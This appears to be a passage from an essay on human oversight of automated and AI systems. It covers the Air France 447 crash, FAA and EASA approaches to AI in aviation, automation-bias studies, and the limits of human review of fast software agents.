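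The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this problem is hard to remove. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it can't handle a situation. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Their skills fade without use, and someone who has only been watching needs time to work out what state the machine is in. Taking over also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

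Bainbridge also argued that if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably judge whether a particular decision is right. This applies directly to learned models. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to intervene.

A pilot who made 200 automatic landings a year for thirty years would have about a 6% chance of ever seeing the runway detector fail. Nearly all practice at taking over would have to come from a simulator, where instructors can reproduce only failures that somebody has thought of.

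### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left for a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the airspeed readings became inconsistent. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic throttle disconnected soon after.

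The flight computers also switched to a reserve mode called alternate law. Normally they prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Alternate law removes that protection, so the co-pilots had to hand-fly an aircraft that behaved differently from the one they were used to, at an altitude where airliners nearly always fly on autopilot.

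The aircraft was still flying level, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The crew needed only to hold the usual nose angle and engine power. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned just before the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

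The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. It also lists the control inputs that destabilised the flight path and the crew's delay in recognising that they had left it. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the cockpit displays and warnings made it harder to diagnose. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The computers also disregarded the wing's angle to the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to have caused the problem.

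AVweb reports that the pilots' training had met regulatory standards, but that the co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the recommendations included better initial and recurrent training and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

Crews can manage a sudden handover. The investigators also studied 13 earlier flights in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and all those crews kept control. But taking over from the runway detector could be harder. The A330's computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed and disconnected the autopilot, whereas a network that is wrong with high confidence keeps running. The pilot would also have less time. At 70 metres per second on a normal 3-degree approach, an aircraft descends about 3.7 metres every second, so a pilot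 who noticed the error at a height of 60 metres would have about 16 seconds before touchdown.

### Equipment or teammate?

Regulators disagree about how pilots should think of a learned system. The FAA has a principle to "avoid personification". It holds that AI cannot be a co-pilot or part of crew resource management, although it can do an autopilot's job and change the crew's tasks. One reason is that when automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for the task passes to the system's designer, and calling the AI a colleague obscures this. The other is that software fails differently from people, so a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect human mistakes from it or try to reason with it.

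The FAA would treat most problems between crews and AI as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI creates a risk that other automation does not. On this view, pilots need training in the system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions, and displays have to make these clear.

EASA plans for what it calls human-AI teaming. It grades systems by how much authority the human user keeps, meaning the ability to decide without the other team member's approval.

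| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Display that picks out nearby traffic |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Adviser that suggests a diversion airport |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, with tasks reassigned during the flight | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
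| 3A | Acts by itself, but the user can override it after an alert | Limited | Fleet of drones with one operator |
| 3B | Acts without supervision | None | Fully autonomous flight |

Part of the disagreement is about wording. EASA also avoids crediting software with awareness, using the term "situation representation" instead, and at Levels 1 and 2 it leaves accountability where it is today. The substantive difference is at Level 2B, where the system may propose a different plan and give reasons for it. EASA wants such a system to detect when a pilot under time pressure makes a poor decision and to propose a better one. Crews would learn "human-AI resource management", modelled on CRM. They would have to know who is doing each task, cross-check the system as they would a colleague, and notice when its representation of the situation differs from their own understanding.

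An AI assistant might have helped the crew of Air France 447. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* describes a European project, HAIKU, whose planned uses include directing a startled single pilot to the relevant instruments. The pilot stays in charge, which makes it a Level 1B system. But an assistant that relied on airspeed readings from the same frozen probes could have given bad advice and left the crew with more to sort out.

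EASA also expects systems at Level 1B and above to provide explanations during operation. The designer must decide what each explanation contains, how detailed it is and when it appears, and ensure that it is valid. An experienced pilot may want less detail than a novice, and any pilot needs a short explanation when busy. A system that can lower the landing gear, for example, should notify the crew first, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies and could startle them. The crew also needs procedures for when a monitor reports that conditions are outside the ODD or that confidence is low.

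EASA accepts that an explanation may be no use during an emergency. The crew would then rely on what they had learned beforehand about how the system works, and could study the explanation afterwards. EASA's approach, like the FAA's, therefore depends on training when pilots need help most urgently.

The FAA's case is stronger on responsibility and on how software fails. Its warning applies especially to systems that speak, because fluent conversation encourages people to expect a colleague's judgement. EASA's plans deal more fully with how crews and systems divide the work. Once a system takes over tasks during a flight, the crew needs rules for sharing and checking them, even if nobody calls the system a teammate. Neither approach shows that crews will catch the system's mistakes. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and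 suggested asking whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations.

### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's bad advice. EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2B.

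The best-known experiments used aids that researchers had scripted, not learned models. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with or without a monitoring aid. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid's advice contradicted accurate instruments, students followed the advice about 65% of the time. Professional pilots made similar mistakes in an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. Those who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although its other instruments looked normal.

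More recent evidence comes from doctors working with learned systems. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given advice without planted errors. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically.

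Skills may also fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study compared 1,443 patients at different times and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

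Explanations do not reliably help people spot a model's mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Continuously pointing out relevant information may work better. In a 2024 study of 32 professional pilots, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of support with a system that recommended a diversion airport. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both.

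These tasks differ too much from landing an aircraft to be used to estimate how often pilots would catch the runway detector's errors. But the results are reason enough not to assume that a pilot will catch nearly every error. A manufacturer that wants to count the pilot as a safeguard should have to measure how often pilots catch the errors, using crews who don't know when the wrong advice is coming.

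### Users without training, and errors without pauses

Most people who use a chatbot or a software agent have no simulator, second crew member or training in how the system fails. An agent can also act faster than anyone can check. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 1,800 an hour, and a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each could examine 120, or about 7%. Approving the rest unread to keep up would not improve safety.

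Aviation will face a similar problem at Level 3A. Suppose one operator oversees 20 drones, each of which raises an alert once in five flying hours. The operator would receive about four alerts an hour and could comfortably spend five minutes on each. But if a storm set off ten alerts at once, the operator would take 45 minutes to reach the last drone.

A developer can reduce the reviewer's load by requiring approval only for consequential actions, such as payments and deletions. If these made up one in 20 of the agent's actions, the reviewer would have 90 an hour to check, which would take 45 minutes. That is feasible, but it is the kind of monotonous watching Bainbridge warned about. The developer needs an automatic safeguard for irreversible actions that cannot wait for a person.

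To keep screeners alert, airport security computers insert images of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags, and managers see how many the screeners miss. A developer could likewise add known bad actions to the approval queue and block them from taking effect. If a reviewer approved 20 out of 100, the developer would know that the reviewer was stopping about 80% of such mistakes. The figure would cover only the kinds of mistake the developer had thought to insert.
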